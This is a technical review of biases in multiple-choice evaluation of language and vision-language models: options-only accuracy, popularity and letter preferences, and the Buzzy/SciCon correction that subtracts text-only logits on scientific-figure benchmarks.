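Accuracy did fall in the larger commercial models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 65.1% with random wrong options and 58.7% with popular ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 62.8% to 55.4%. However, in the same results, Claude chose one of the two most popular options on 50.5% of the items in the popular set. The correct answer is always the least popular of the four, so all of those choices were wrong, but an accuracy of 58.7% means Claude was wrong on only 41.3% of the items. At least one of the two figures must be wrong, so these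 drops are weak evidence until someone explains the discrepancy.

PopDebias, a correction that lowers an option's probability according to its popularity, raised the accuracy of eight models by an average of 27.6 points on the popular set. However, the answer is always the least popular option in that set, so a rule that simply picked the least popular option would score 100%. The gain was about two points when the wrong options were, where possible, less popular than the answer.

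Abdallah and colleagues disagree with Cao and colleagues mostly because the two groups investigated different things. Cao and colleagues hid the question from models and tested whether the appeal of the correct answer explains why models choose it, while Abdallah and colleagues showed the question and examined which wrong answer attracts a model that fails. Cao and colleagues also define popularity as anything that makes a particular model favour an option, whereas Abdallah and colleagues define it by page views.

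A preference for well-known options could therefore explain a limited share of options-only success on MMLU and still cause many errors on questions about people and places. It lowers accuracy on PopMCQ, where correct answers tend to be obscure, but would raise it on a benchmark where the correct answers are usually the better-known options.

### How the other options change a preference

A model's preference for one option over another can depend on the other options in the list. If each option had a fixed logit, adding a third option would lower the probabilities of the other two but leave their ratio unchanged. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. A model that reads the whole list before scoring the options may not satisfy it.

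Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested this on jev-1.13.0, a commercial model that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. The model sorted banking queries, requests to a digital assistant and news stories into categories. For each text, they took the correct label and its strongest rival, then added one more label. They registered their hypotheses and analysis before making almost 300,000 calls to the model.

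They measured the change in the natural log of the ratio between the two original labels' probabilities, which is on the same scale as a difference in logits. The shifts below are for the banking and assistant tasks, and include only texts where both original labels had a probability of at least 5%, about a quarter of the total. The exception is the last column, which covers all the banking texts.

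| Added label | Typical size of shift | Average shift toward the correct label | Top choice changes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated field | 0.20–0.23 | +0.05 | 5.6 |
| Random, from the same task | 0.20–0.21 | +0.03 | 5.8 |
| Similar to the correct label | 0.26–0.31 | +0.01 | 5.3 |
| Similar to the rival | 0.24–0.32 | +0.10 | 5.4 |
| Paraphrase of the rival | 0.43–0.52 | +0.36 | 14.7 |

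The typical size is a root mean square, calculated after the researchers removed run-to-run noise of 0.15 to 0.17. Even an unrelated label shifted the balance, although it received at most 0.1% of the probability. The rival lost the most when the new label resembled it. A paraphrase of the rival took probability mostly from the rival itself, so the probability of the correct label fell only from 0.656 to 0.640. It would have fallen to about 0.49 if both original labels had kept their scores and the paraphrase had scored the same as the rival.

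Longer lists had larger effects. When unrelated labels were added as padding, the typical shift grew from 0.26 with four options to 1.02 with 255, and accuracy on all texts fell from 85.3% with two options to 81.4% with 255. Adding a single option barely affected accuracy.

Rajput and colleagues could remove the dependence by asking a separate yes/no question about each option, but the model then picked the correct label 8.7 points less often. Comparing the options seems to help the model choose, even though it makes the probabilities harder to interpret.

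These results come from one version of one model on classification tasks. The researchers also tested Qwen3.5-4B-Base with all the options in the prompt, which is closer to an ordinary benchmark test. Adding one option typically shifted that model's balance between the other options by 0.70 to 1.10. In the MMSci example, the wrong caption C led the correct caption B by 1.10 logits, so a different fourth caption could plausibly change which one the model prefers on an item like that.

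Researchers therefore can't safely measure a model's preference for an answer text once and reuse it wherever the text appears. Buzzy avoids this problem by measuring the preference again for each item, with the same options listed. But the dependence makes Cao and colleagues' replacement experiment harder to interpret, because new wrong options can change how strongly a model favours the correct answer even if it has never seen the item before.

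### Is success without the question a flaw?

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,000 items each from ARC, MMLU and the graduate-level benchmark SuperGPQA. All the models scored well above chance when shown the options without the question, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Their paper, *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, argues that high options-only accuracy is often not a sign of a faulty benchmark or a cheating model, although many researchers treat it as one.

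Letting the models reason before answering raised options-only accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, but it raised accuracy in most combinations when the models could also see the question. Longer reasoning made little further difference to options-only accuracy. Adding "I don't know" as an option lowered options-only accuracy by at most about five points, so the models were not choosing an answer only because they had to.

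The researchers then read 180 pieces of written reasoning from three models on ARC, half of which had led to a correct answer. The models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements, noticed patterns and guessed the missing question. They also relied on shallow cues, for example by choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. Reasoning that used a shallow cue had about half the odds of reaching the correct answer. On MMLU, no strategy clearly predicted success or failure.

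When a model tried to guess the question and then answered correctly, its guess had the same meaning as the original question 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it answered incorrectly, the figures were 9% and 13%. This is good evidence that models can often reconstruct the question, but it doesn't show how many of their correct answers depend on it. A capable model that had found the original question would rarely answer it incorrectly, so some of the gap is inevitable. A model might also choose the correct option for another reason and then write a question to fit it.

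The researchers checked whether the written reasoning was informative. GPT-5 could predict a model's choice from it more than 90% of the time. They also altered 42 items, for instance by duplicating the correct option, and the models always either changed their answer or mentioned the alteration. These checks suggest that the reasoning is connected to the answer, but not that the models guessed the question before choosing an answer. The researchers also can't rule out that models had seen some of the items in training, although none of the guessed questions matched the original word for word.

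Some successes were clearly shallow. One item asked what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that releases heat) and offered a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine because it was the only item that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model chose the glass bottle.

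*BenchMarker* (2026) tries to separate the two kinds of success automatically. In one of its examples, the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the soda can because it is the only drink, or because it infers that the question is about recycling. The tool has three strong models answer from the options alone and then guess the question, and a language model judges whether the guess matches the original. It reports a shortcut only if the models choose correctly and the guess does not match. GPT-5's judgments of whether the questions matched agreed with those of human annotators on 82% of items, compared with 64% for always reporting no shortcut.

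Under this definition, the tool reported shortcuts in only 6% of items on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, even though the models answered 83% correctly from the options. But a model that had memorized an item could also reproduce its question and so pass the test. BenchMarker checks for contamination separately by searching the web, and it found 47% of the TruthfulQA items online, so some of the apparent question inference there could be recall.

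A mismatch doesn't prove that the model used a shallow cue, either. In 2024 experiments by Balepur and colleagues, LLaMA-2 sometimes inferred a different question with the same answer as the original. BenchMarker would count this as a shortcut.

The shortcuts the tool reports do not seem to inflate scores much. Averaged over 12 benchmarks, ten models scored 73% on the items with reported shortcuts and 77% on the rest, and removing those items left the models' ranking unchanged. In contrast, when models were given the question, they did much better on items they could also solve from the options alone. This pattern would result if much options-only success comes from knowing the subject, but memorization would produce it too.

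Whether options-only success is a flaw depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. A model that reconstructs a question about photosynthesis from its options and answers it correctly has demonstrated some knowledge of biology, so it is reasonable to defend options-only success on a test of knowledge. That defence is much weaker for a test of reading figures such as MMSci, where knowledge of the field can help identify plausible captions but usually isn't enough to determine which one describes the figure.

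## How the bias differs between benchmarks and fields

The options alone reveal much more about the correct answers in some benchmarks than in others. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, measured this by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. If a benchmark had its own training set, they trained the model on that and tested it on the test set. Otherwise, they trained it on a random half of the test items and tested it on the other half.

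| Benchmark | Chance (%) | Classifier accuracy (%) | Share of the distance from chance to a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25 | 39 | 0.19 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34 | 0.27 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 | 0.34 |
| MMMU-Pro | 10 | 51 | 0.46 |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50 | 83 | 0.66 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 87 | 0.83 |
| GoldenSwag | 25 | 93 | 0.91 |

Without the rescaling in the last column, MMLU (39%) would seem to have a larger bias than SuperGPQA (34%). MMLU-Pro and MMMU-Pro are harder, ten-option versions of MMLU and MMMU. On MMMU-Pro, the classifier saw neither the question nor the image. The HellaSwag figure may come from a smaller classifier, DeBERTa, because the paper refers to DeBERTa's results when giving it.

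SuperGPQA attempts to expand GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with the help of language models. GPQA took explicit measures against options-only shortcuts, so the 34% should not be applied to it.

GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag that other researchers selected to remove HellaSwag's flaws. Models prompted with the options do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the trained classifier did better. The ranking of the benchmarks therefore depends partly on whether the model is trained or prompted. A trained classifier finds patterns that a prompted model may never use. For example, Qwen3-4B scored 41% on MMLU-Pro after training but 23% when prompted.

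Chandak and colleagues describe their accuracies as lower bounds, since another classifier might separate the options better. This is clearly true of MMLU, where Cao and colleagues found that the much larger Qwen2-72B scored 48.8% from the options alone, without any special training. A weaker classifier can also miss the bias. DeBERTa, with about 500 million parameters, did about as well as Qwen3-4B on MMLU but learned nothing on MMLU-Pro or SuperGPQA, apparently because it couldn't handle ten options. The amount of training data also varies between benchmarks, which may explain some of the differences in the table.

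A cue in the options doesn't necessarily affect a model that can see the question. One MMLU-Pro item asks for the total change in entropy when a sample of nitrogen doubles its volume in a reversible expansion. The correct option, 0, stands out because the other nine are all numbers followed by the unit J/K. Gemma3-27B calculated 2.88 J/K, the change for the gas without its surroundings, and chose the nearest option, 3.2 J/K.

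### Subjects within MMLU

An average over a whole benchmark can hide large differences between subjects. Cao and colleagues found that Qwen2-72B's options-only accuracy on MMLU exceeded 50%, twice the chance level, in more than half of the subjects. The subjects they chart include international law, astronomy, nutrition, European history and professional medicine. In subjects such as algebra and logic, where the options are often numbers or combinations of true and false, all 17 models they tested scored close to chance.

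This pattern fits every explanation of options-only success discussed so far, so the breakdown shows where the bias is large but doesn't help much in choosing between causes. A model can infer a good deal about the missing question from four sentences about treaties, but almost nothing from the numbers 2, 3, 4 and 6. Memory would also help less in algebra, because many items can share the same four options with different correct answers.

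Chandak and colleagues found a related difference between fields when they looked for MMLU-Pro questions that make sense without their options. A language model rated each of the roughly 12,000 questions, and about 5,500 passed. Questions with numerical answers, as in engineering, mathematics, physics and chemistry, passed more often. They then sampled 800 questions evenly across subjects and checked them by hand, keeping 493 that were specific enough and had a single answer. The shares of questions from law, psychology and history fell considerably. In these fields the options often help define the task, so a model has to read them closely even when it answers properly.

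In mathematics, answer options can inflate scores considerably even when a model that sees only the options scores near chance. Chandak and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B's multiple-choice results on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, with a rule-based check of its free answers. Agreement between the two was only 0.26 on Scott's π, where zero is the agreement expected by chance and one is perfect agreement. In 85% of the disagreements, the model's multiple-choice answer was marked right and its free answer wrong. Lucky guesses must explain some of these cases, but options also let a model check candidate answers or pick the number nearest to a faulty result.

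### Letter preferences and difficulty

Letter and position preferences also vary, though most of the evidence concerns difficulty more than subject matter. Atabuzzaman, Asgarov and Thomas (2025), in *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models*, gave models easy, medium and hard questions about images, with the letters in the usual order and in reverse. LLaVA-v1.5-13B's letter preferences grew stronger as the questions became harder. InternVL2.5-8B stayed more balanced but leaned slightly more toward A on harder questions, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B showed letter and position preferences that were difficult to separate.

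This agrees with the finding by Ok and colleagues that reordering mostly changes answers that a model is uncertain about. If organic chemistry is harder for a model than geography, the model will probably show more letter bias in chemistry, even if nothing about chemical questions encourages it. A fair comparison between fields would therefore need questions of similar difficulty for that model.

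Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs Understand Order?*, consider difficulty, domain and image type as separate influences on a model's robustness. They tested 14 vision-language models on MMMU, MMBench and CVQA, and found that predictions were sensitive to the order of the options and to the order of the image and the text. Separating domain from image type is sensible because medicine has many scans and economics has many line charts. An apparent difference between fields may come from how well a model reads each kind of image.

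Other benchmarks seem almost unaffected by the order of the options. *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark with questions about images, shuffled the options and found that accuracy changed by only 0.33 percentage points and the ranking of models stayed the same. This is reassuring for the benchmark's overall conclusions, but it doesn't show that individual answers were stable, because answers that become right can offset answers that become wrong. Zhang counted changed answers on MMMU instead of changes in accuracy, so we can't use the two results to determine which benchmark has the stronger bias.

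If language models write the questions, the distribution of correct answers across positions can also differ by field. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that models writing multiple-choice questions generally placed the correct answers less evenly in history and geography than in mathematics. Giving the models a passage to base the questions on did not solve the problem, and vision-language models also placed answers unevenly. On a benchmark built this way, a model that favours the most common correct letter would gain more in history than in mathematics. Shuffling the options before publishing the benchmark would prevent this.

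### What could produce the differences

The contrast between verbal and numerical options is a plausible explanation for the differences within MMLU, and probably the simplest, but the evidence is only a comparison of existing subjects, which also differ in difficulty and in how often their questions appear online. A direct test would keep the questions and change the form of the options, for example by replacing exact numbers with descriptions such as "slightly more than double". None of the studies discussed here did this. The entropy item shows that numerical options can contain obvious cues if their format is inconsistent.

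There is stronger evidence that the choice of distractors matters, because replacing them sharply lowered options-only accuracy in the experiment by Cao and colleagues. Chandak and colleagues suspect that distractors written by language models make the problem worse. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the extra wrong options that took MMLU-Pro from four options to ten. If the classifier could recognize and ignore all the extra options, it would be choosing among four, as on MMLU, and should score about 39%. It scored 41%, so the extra options seem to have made the task no harder for it. This is only suggestive, because the two benchmarks don't contain exactly the same questions.

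The classifier can also tell right answers from wrong ones when a language model wrote both. It scored 61% on an imitation of MMLU produced by YourBench, a tool that uses a language model to write questions and options from a document. The right and wrong answers were easier to tell apart than in the original MMLU. Perhaps a model writes a true statement taken from a document differently from a false one it has to invent. To test whether it matters who writes the distractors, researchers would need human and machine distractors for the same questions, in equal numbers.

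The number of options doesn't explain much by itself. The three ten-option benchmarks in the table range from 0.27 to 0.46 on the rescaled measure, and the four-option benchmarks range from 0.19 to 0.91. More options lower the chance level, but they also give a model more to compare. TruthfulQA's maintainers cut its options from four to two after other researchers showed that picking the odd one out worked well, but the classifier still scored 83%. None of these comparisons varies only the number of options.

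Exposure in training is harder to judge, because the contamination experiments by Cao and colleagues don't measure how much exposure public models had to each benchmark or field. Exposure is unlikely to explain all options-only success, though. Much of the information must be in the options themselves, because DeBERTa, an old and small model, could separate right from wrong options on held-out items from MMLU, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA v2 about as well as Qwen3-4B.

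### Three benchmarks of scientific figures

Three of the five benchmarks in Buzzy's evaluation consist of scientific images. The task in each is mainly to match an image with a text, but Roh and colleagues describe quite different materials.

| Benchmark | Source | Matching task | Options in the published example | Qwen3.5-9B accuracy (%) / macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | Covers of leading scientific journals and their descriptions | Cover to description | 4 | 81.4 / 81.4 |
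| SciFIBench | Figures and captions from papers on the preprint server arXiv | Figure to caption, and caption to figure | 5 | 55.1 / 54.7 |
| MMSci | Figures from articles in *Nature Communications* | Whole figure to caption, panel to subcaption, and subcaption to panel | 4 | 46.5 / 29.1 |

The last column is for the model without any correction. MAC, which is updated periodically to follow new research, tests whether a model can connect an often artistic cover image with a scientific story. In one item, the cover shows large round ponds surrounded by coastal vegetation, and the correct description concerns mangroves lost to shrimp farming. The wrong options describe drought in California, an algal bloom and young people facing climate change. All four are sensible environmental stories, so the text gives little reason to choose the correct one. One of the five models, which include Qwen3.5-4B,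 chose the drought.

SciFIBench is closer to ordinary technical reading. It used an automatic filter to find wrong captions that are easily confused with the right one, and people then checked them. In the published example, the figure comes from a simulation about income and reported satisfaction, with a parameter ρ set to zero. Three of the four wrong captions concern the same simulation, and one of them compares ρ = 0 with ρ = 1, which the figure doesn't do. The model gave that caption a probability of 0.52, against 0.40 for the correct one.

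MMSci covers microscopy images, diagrams, experimental results and molecular structures. Some items require only a general understanding of the figure, while others ask which panel matches a short subcaption. When the options are panels or whole figures, as in one of the SciFIBench tasks, most of what distinguishes them is lost without the images. The text-only score for such an item may reflect little more than a preference for certain answer letters, whereas the score for a caption-matching item also reflects the wording of four or five captions. A single benchmark can therefore mix two kinds of text-only preference.

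MMSci's answer letters also appear to be much less balanced than those of the other two benchmarks. When Roh and colleagues prompted the five models to rely on the image, without correcting the models' scores, accuracy exceeded macro-F1 by 15 to 27 points for every model on MMSci, but by no more than about two points on MAC and SciFIBench.

Molmo-7B-D's result is extreme enough to put a lower limit on the number of letters. Its accuracy on MMSci was 31.6%, and its macro-F1 was 8.5. For any letter, F1 is

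F1 = 2t / (p + q)

where t is the share of all items that the model answers correctly with that letter, p is the share on which it chooses the letter, and q is the share on which the letter is correct. The items counted in both p and q are exactly those in t, so p + q cannot exceed 1 + t. Since t cannot exceed the overall accuracy a, the F1 scores of all the letters must add up to at least 2a / (1 + a), which is 0.48 here. An average of 0.085 then requires at least 0.48 / 0.085 = 5.7 letters, and therefore six.

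The published MMSci example has four options, but some items must have at least six, so 25% is not the right chance level for the whole benchmark. If a model always chose the same letter on a six-letter test, and that letter was correct on 31.6% of items, its macro-F1 would be 8.0. Molmo's macro-F1 is 8.5, so it probably chose one letter almost every time, and that letter is probably correct on about three items in ten. A model's letter preference can therefore raise or lower its accuracy on MMSci, depending on which letter it favours.

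### How far the figure moves the answer

Roh and colleagues measured the effect of the image by comparing each model's answer probabilities with and without it. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions. If P is the distribution with the image and Q the distribution without it, let M be their average, (P + Q) / 2. Then

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(c) log[P(c) / M(c)] + ½ Σ Q(c) log[Q(c) / M(c)]

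where both sums run over the options c. The divergence is zero if the image changes nothing. With natural logarithms, its maximum is about 0.69, which it reaches when the two distributions have no option in common.

In the MMSci example about DNA marks, the figure lowered the probability of the wrong caption from 0.91 to 0.72. The divergence is about 0.045 if options A and D shared the remaining probability equally. In the SciFIBench example, the probability of the wrong caption fell from 0.92 to 0.52 and that of the correct one rose from almost zero to 0.40, which gives a divergence of roughly 0.16. The figure changed the second model's probabilities much more, but both answers were still wrong.

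The researchers split each benchmark's items by whether the model answered them correctly with the image. The median divergence was higher for correct answers on MAC, SciFIBench and MMSci, and on the general benchmarks MMBench and MMStar. The researchers conclude that wrong answers stay closer to the model's text-only preference, and that a large departure from this preference is a sign of real visual reasoning.

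The consistency across five benchmarks is useful evidence, but confidence could produce much of the pattern. Suppose a model gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 without the image. If the image raises one option to 0.97 and lowers the others to 0.01, the divergence is 0.32, but if it raises that option only to 0.40 and lowers the others to 0.20, the divergence is 0.013. Models are usually right more often when they are confident, so correct answers would have a higher divergence here even though the text-only preference favoured no option. Comparing correct and wrong answers with similar confidence would help separate the effect of confidence from that of text-only preference.

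The divergence also doesn't show whether the image moved the model toward the correct caption or a wrong one. It can be small even for a correct answer if the question and options already made that answer obvious, as in the earlier example of chloroplasts and photosynthesis.

These properties make the size of the divergence hard to compare between benchmarks, and so does the number of options. If a model has no preference among the options without the image and is certain of one with it, the divergence is 0.38 with four options, 0.42 with five and 0.53 with ten. A higher median on SciFIBench than on MAC could therefore partly reflect SciFIBench's extra option.

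Item selection can also determine whether the text-only preference helps or misleads. MMStar used language models and vision-language models, followed by human review, to keep only questions that need the image. This filter removes many items on which the text-only preference is right, but not those on which it is confidently wrong. One remaining item shows people photographing a large Christmas tree. With or without the image, the model strongly prefers a wrong caption that shares several words with the correct one. SciFIBench's search for confusable captions may have a similar effect. On an unfiltered exam, a preference of the same strength would more often favor the correct answer.

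## Subtracting the text-only preference

Buzzy measures a model's text-only preference for each item by asking the question twice, once with the figure and once without. SciCon is the same method. It uses the same formula, and the published accuracies are identical for the models and benchmarks that appear under both names.

### Two passes and a subtraction

In the first pass, the model receives the figure, the question and the lettered options, and the evaluator records the logit of each letter. For the second pass, the evaluator removes the figure and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. The corrected score of option c is

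score(c) = ℓ_fig(c) − α × ℓ_text(c)

where ℓ_fig is the logit with the figure, ℓ_text is the logit without it, and α is the correction weight. The option with the highest corrected score becomes the answer. With α = 0, this is the model's ordinary answer. The method needs no training and no answer key.

Only the differences between logits matter, so log-probabilities work just as well. Readers can therefore check the MMSci example about DNA marks using its published probabilities.

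| | C (wrong) | B (correct) | Lead of C over B (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the figure | 0.72 | 0.24 | 1.10 |
| Without the figure | 0.91 | 0.04 | 3.12 |
| Corrected, α = 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.54 | −0.46 |

The corrected lead is 1.10 − 0.5 × 3.12 = −0.46, which puts B ahead. The corrected probabilities assume that options A and D share the remaining probability equally in both passes.

That assumption matters because the subtraction rewards an option for scoring badly without the figure. If A had a probability of 0.04 with the figure and 0.001 without it, A would narrowly beat B after the correction, even though the model gave A a low probability in both passes.

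### The flip threshold

Suppose a model's ordinary answer is w, and c is another option. The correction lets c overtake w when α times the lead of w without the figure is larger than the lead of w with it. The weight at which the two options tie is the flip threshold:

threshold = [ℓ_fig(w) − ℓ_fig(c)] / [ℓ_text(w) − ℓ_text(c)]

For captions C and B in the MMSci example, the threshold is 1.10 / 3.12, or about 0.35. Any larger weight puts B ahead of C. If w has no lead over c without the figure, no positive weight lets c overtake it. An item with several options has a threshold for each rival, and the answer first changes at the lowest one. A larger weight may change the answer again.

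The threshold is also the share of the text-only lead that remains when the model sees the figure. The figure removed 65% of C's lead over B, leaving 35%. A weight of 0.5 therefore changes an answer when the figure has removed more than half of its text-only lead. A threshold above 1 means the figure increased the lead. With a weight of 1 or less, an option can overtake the ordinary answer only if the figure moved the comparison in its favour.

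This property is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee that the figure moved the model toward the correct answer. The arithmetic is the same when w is correct and c is wrong, so a correction can also turn right answers into wrong ones.

Thresholds can differ widely between items. In the SciFIBench example about income and satisfaction, the wrong caption led the correct one by only 0.25 logits with the figure (probabilities of 0.52 and 0.40). The correction raised the correct caption's probability to 0.87, leaving at most 0.13 for the wrong one. The wrong caption's lead without the figure must therefore have been at least 4.3 logits, so the threshold was at most 0.06. Even a very light correction would have fixed that item, whereas a weight of 0.3 would not have fixed the MMSci item.

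### Earlier versions of the idea

Researchers measured models' preferences on uninformative inputs before they applied the idea to images. Contextual calibration, a method for text classification, gives a language model a prompt in which a placeholder such as "N/A" replaces the text to classify. It then rescales the model's answer probabilities so that all answers are equally likely for this input.

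Another approach scores an answer by its pointwise mutual information with the evidence, which is the log of how much more probable the evidence makes the answer:

PMI(c; evidence) = log p(c | evidence) − log p(c)

The correction for cloze scoring that Qian and colleagues describe has this form, as does Buzzy with α = 1. Buzzy's score is then the pointwise mutual information between the figure and the answer, given the question and options, apart from a constant that all the options share. With α = 0.5, Buzzy subtracts only half of the text-only term.

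Contrastive decoding applies a similar subtraction while a model generates text. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, defines it as searching for the next token that maximizes a weighted difference between two sets of logits. The two sets may come from different models, or from one model with and without a passage of context. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) compares the original image with a distorted copy, usually with added noise. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) keeps the image the same but adds a misleading instruction to the second prompt. Both methods are meant to reduce hallucination, in which a model describes objects that aren't in the image.

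Subtracting a prediction made without the image also predates SciCon. *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding* (2024) introduced M3ID, which aims to maximize the mutual information between the generated text and the image. According to *CRoPS* (2026), M3ID does so by removing all the image tokens for its second prediction, and its weight changes as the text gets longer.

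Roh and colleagues did not compare Buzzy with M3ID, but the two would behave differently on a multiple-choice test. *Lost in Contrast* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives M3ID's standard settings, which apply the subtraction only if the most likely token has a probability below 0.3. With four options, the most likely letter will nearly always exceed that, so M3ID would leave most answers unchanged, including the wrong one in the MMSci example. Buzzy applies its correction to every item, however confident the model is.

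### Why the weight is 0.5

VCD and ICD combine their two sets of logits as

score(c) = (1 + a) × ℓ_orig(c) − a × ℓ_ref(c)

where ℓ_orig comes from the normal input, ℓ_ref comes from the altered one, and a is the strength of the contrast. The usual setting is a = 1, which gives twice the original logit minus the reference logit. Halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged and gives the original logit minus 0.5 times the reference. Roh and colleagues chose α = 0.5 to match this ratio of 2 to −1. They did not fit it to data, although a later comparison of five weights also put 0.5 highest on average.

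Any contrast strength converts to Buzzy's scale in the same way:

α = a / (1 + a)

A strength of 3 corresponds to α = 0.75, and no strength, however large, reaches α = 1.

Matching the ratio makes the comparison with VCD fairer, because the two methods then differ mainly in what they subtract. The match is a weaker reason to expect 0.5 to be the best weight for Buzzy, because a model's preferences may be much stronger or weaker with a noisy image than with no image. The same ratio can therefore produce corrections of very different sizes.

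### Results on five benchmarks

The September 2026 evaluation covers five models and the benchmarks MAC, SciFIBench, MMSci, MMBench and MMStar. The table gives each model's average accuracy across the benchmarks. ALC is Atabuzzaman, Asgarov and Thomas's correction for letter and position preferences. Ordinary decoding picks the option with the highest uncorrected score.

| Model | Ordinary | ICD | ALC | VCD | Buzzy |
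|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 53.45 | 47.69 | 53.86 | 53.81 | 56.52 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60.09 | 58.69 | 59.08 | 61.22 | 63.05 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 52.75 | 51.86 | 52.84 | 55.36 | 57.09 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 44.10 | 41.66 | 44.54 | 46.45 | 46.93 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 61.87 | 57.92 | 60.74 | 62.40 | 65.59 |
| Average | 54.45 | 51.56 | 54.21 | 55.85 | 57.84 |

Buzzy has the highest average for every model. Its overall lead is 3.4 points over ordinary decoding and 2.0 points over VCD, the best of the other methods. The lead nearly disappears for Molmo, which reached 46.80% with only a prompt to rely on the image. The averages give each benchmark equal weight, so the 1,000 items in SciFIBench count as much as the 4,329 in MMBench.

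Roh and colleagues tested the differences with McNemar's test, which uses only the items that one method answers correctly and the other does not. If the methods were equally good, each should be right on about half of these items. For Qwen3.5-4B, Buzzy's gain over ordinary decoding was significant at the 5% level on all five benchmarks. Its gain over VCD was significant on the three scientific benchmarks but not on MMBench or MMStar. A nonsignificant result doesn't show that two methods are equally good, particularly on a small benchmark. For example, a gain of 4.3 points over ordinary decoding on MAC was barely significant (p = 0.049), while a gain of 4.6 points on the much larger MMSci had a p-value below one in a trillion.

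On MMSci, Buzzy raised Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy from 38.8% to 43.4% but lowered its macro-F1 from 20.5 to 19.1. Phi-3.5's accuracy rose from 47.8% to 52.7% while its macro-F1 fell from 34.4 to 29.9. MMSci's correct answers seem to be unevenly distributed among the letters, so part of these accuracy gains could come from choosing a common letter more often. That can't explain all of Buzzy's results, because Qwen3.5-9B improved on both measures on MMSci, and both measures rose on MAC for all three of these models.

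The method's project page, *SCICON* (Roh, Jo and colleagues, 2026), also has results for Llama-3.2-11B and Gemma-4-E4B, but only on the three scientific benchmarks. The September version does not include these two models.

| Model | Method | MAC | SciFIBench | MMSci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | Ordinary | 68.81 | 60.50 | 60.90 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | VCD | 72.78 | 63.20 | 63.19 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | SciCon | 71.25 | 63.20 | 61.47 |
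| Gemma-4-E4B | Ordinary | 66.97 | 53.50 | 59.28 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | VCD | 68.81 | 48.00 | 56.18 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | SciCon | 66.97 | 56.40 | 64.11 |

For Llama, VCD beats SciCon on two benchmarks, ties on the third, and averages about 1.1 points higher. For Gemma, SciCon is far ahead on two benchmarks but makes no difference to accuracy on MAC. The claim that text-only subtraction is better than ordinary decoding holds up well on average across seven models. Its advantage over VCD is less consistent, and varies more between models than the September results alone suggest.

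The correction still helped after the model was trained to read charts. Fine-tuned on 7,398 questions about charts, Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 68.6% on the same five benchmarks with ordinary decoding, 69.4% with VCD and 70.5% with Buzzy.

### Replacing the image

A higher score doesn't by itself show that the correction makes a model rely more on the figure. To investigate this, Roh and colleagues separated the part of a model's ordinary scores that follows its text-only preference from the part that doesn't. Let m be the list of an item's logits with the figure and t the list without it, each shifted so that its average is zero. Then

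β = (m · t) / (t · t)

r = m − βt

where the dot means multiplying the two lists option by option and adding up the results. The number β measures how much of the text-only pattern the ordinary scores contain, and r is the remainder. Buzzy's corrected scores are (β − α)t + r, so the method weakens the text-only pattern and leaves the remainder alone. In the MMSci example, β is about 0.87 if options A and D share the leftover probability equally. A weight of 0.5 therefore removes a little over half of the pattern.

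The researchers then replaced the figure with another image from the same benchmark, either the most similar one or a random one. For each item, they checked whether r favoured the correct answer over one wrong answer, which they kept the same for all the images.

| Items whose answer Buzzy changed | Original image (%) | Similar image (%) | Random image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From wrong to right | 80.8 | 58.1 | 52.3 |
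| From right to wrong | 17.2 | 17.6 | 27.0 |

The remainder clearly depends on the image. In the first row, it favours the correct answer much more often with the right image than with a random one, as expected if it contains visual evidence.

However, the researchers' selection of items builds in some of this result. When Buzzy corrects an item, the flip threshold between its wrong and right answers must be below 0.5. By the formulas above, r favours the right answer exactly when β exceeds that threshold. Every corrected item with a β of at least 0.5 therefore must count as a success with the original image. A different image would probably weaken the result even if r contained only image-dependent noise.

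The second row has the same problem in reverse. There, the remainder usually favours the wrong answer with the original image, and less often with a random one. The test thus shows that the correction gives more influence to something from the image, which may be evidence or a misreading. Running the test on all items, including those whose answers did not change, would avoid the selection problem.

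The results for MAC also break the expected order. The remainder favoured the correct answer for 70.6% of the corrected items with the original image, 11.8% with a similar image and 35.3% with a random one. These percentages could come from as few as 17 items, so the reversal between similar and random images may be due to chance.

### Cost and access

The second pass takes relatively little compute because it has no image to process. Attention compares tokens with one another, so the compute it needs grows with the square of the prompt's length. If an item had 250 text tokens and 1,000 image tokens, the text-only pass would add 4% to the attention compute. VCD and ICD double the attention compute because they process the image in both passes.

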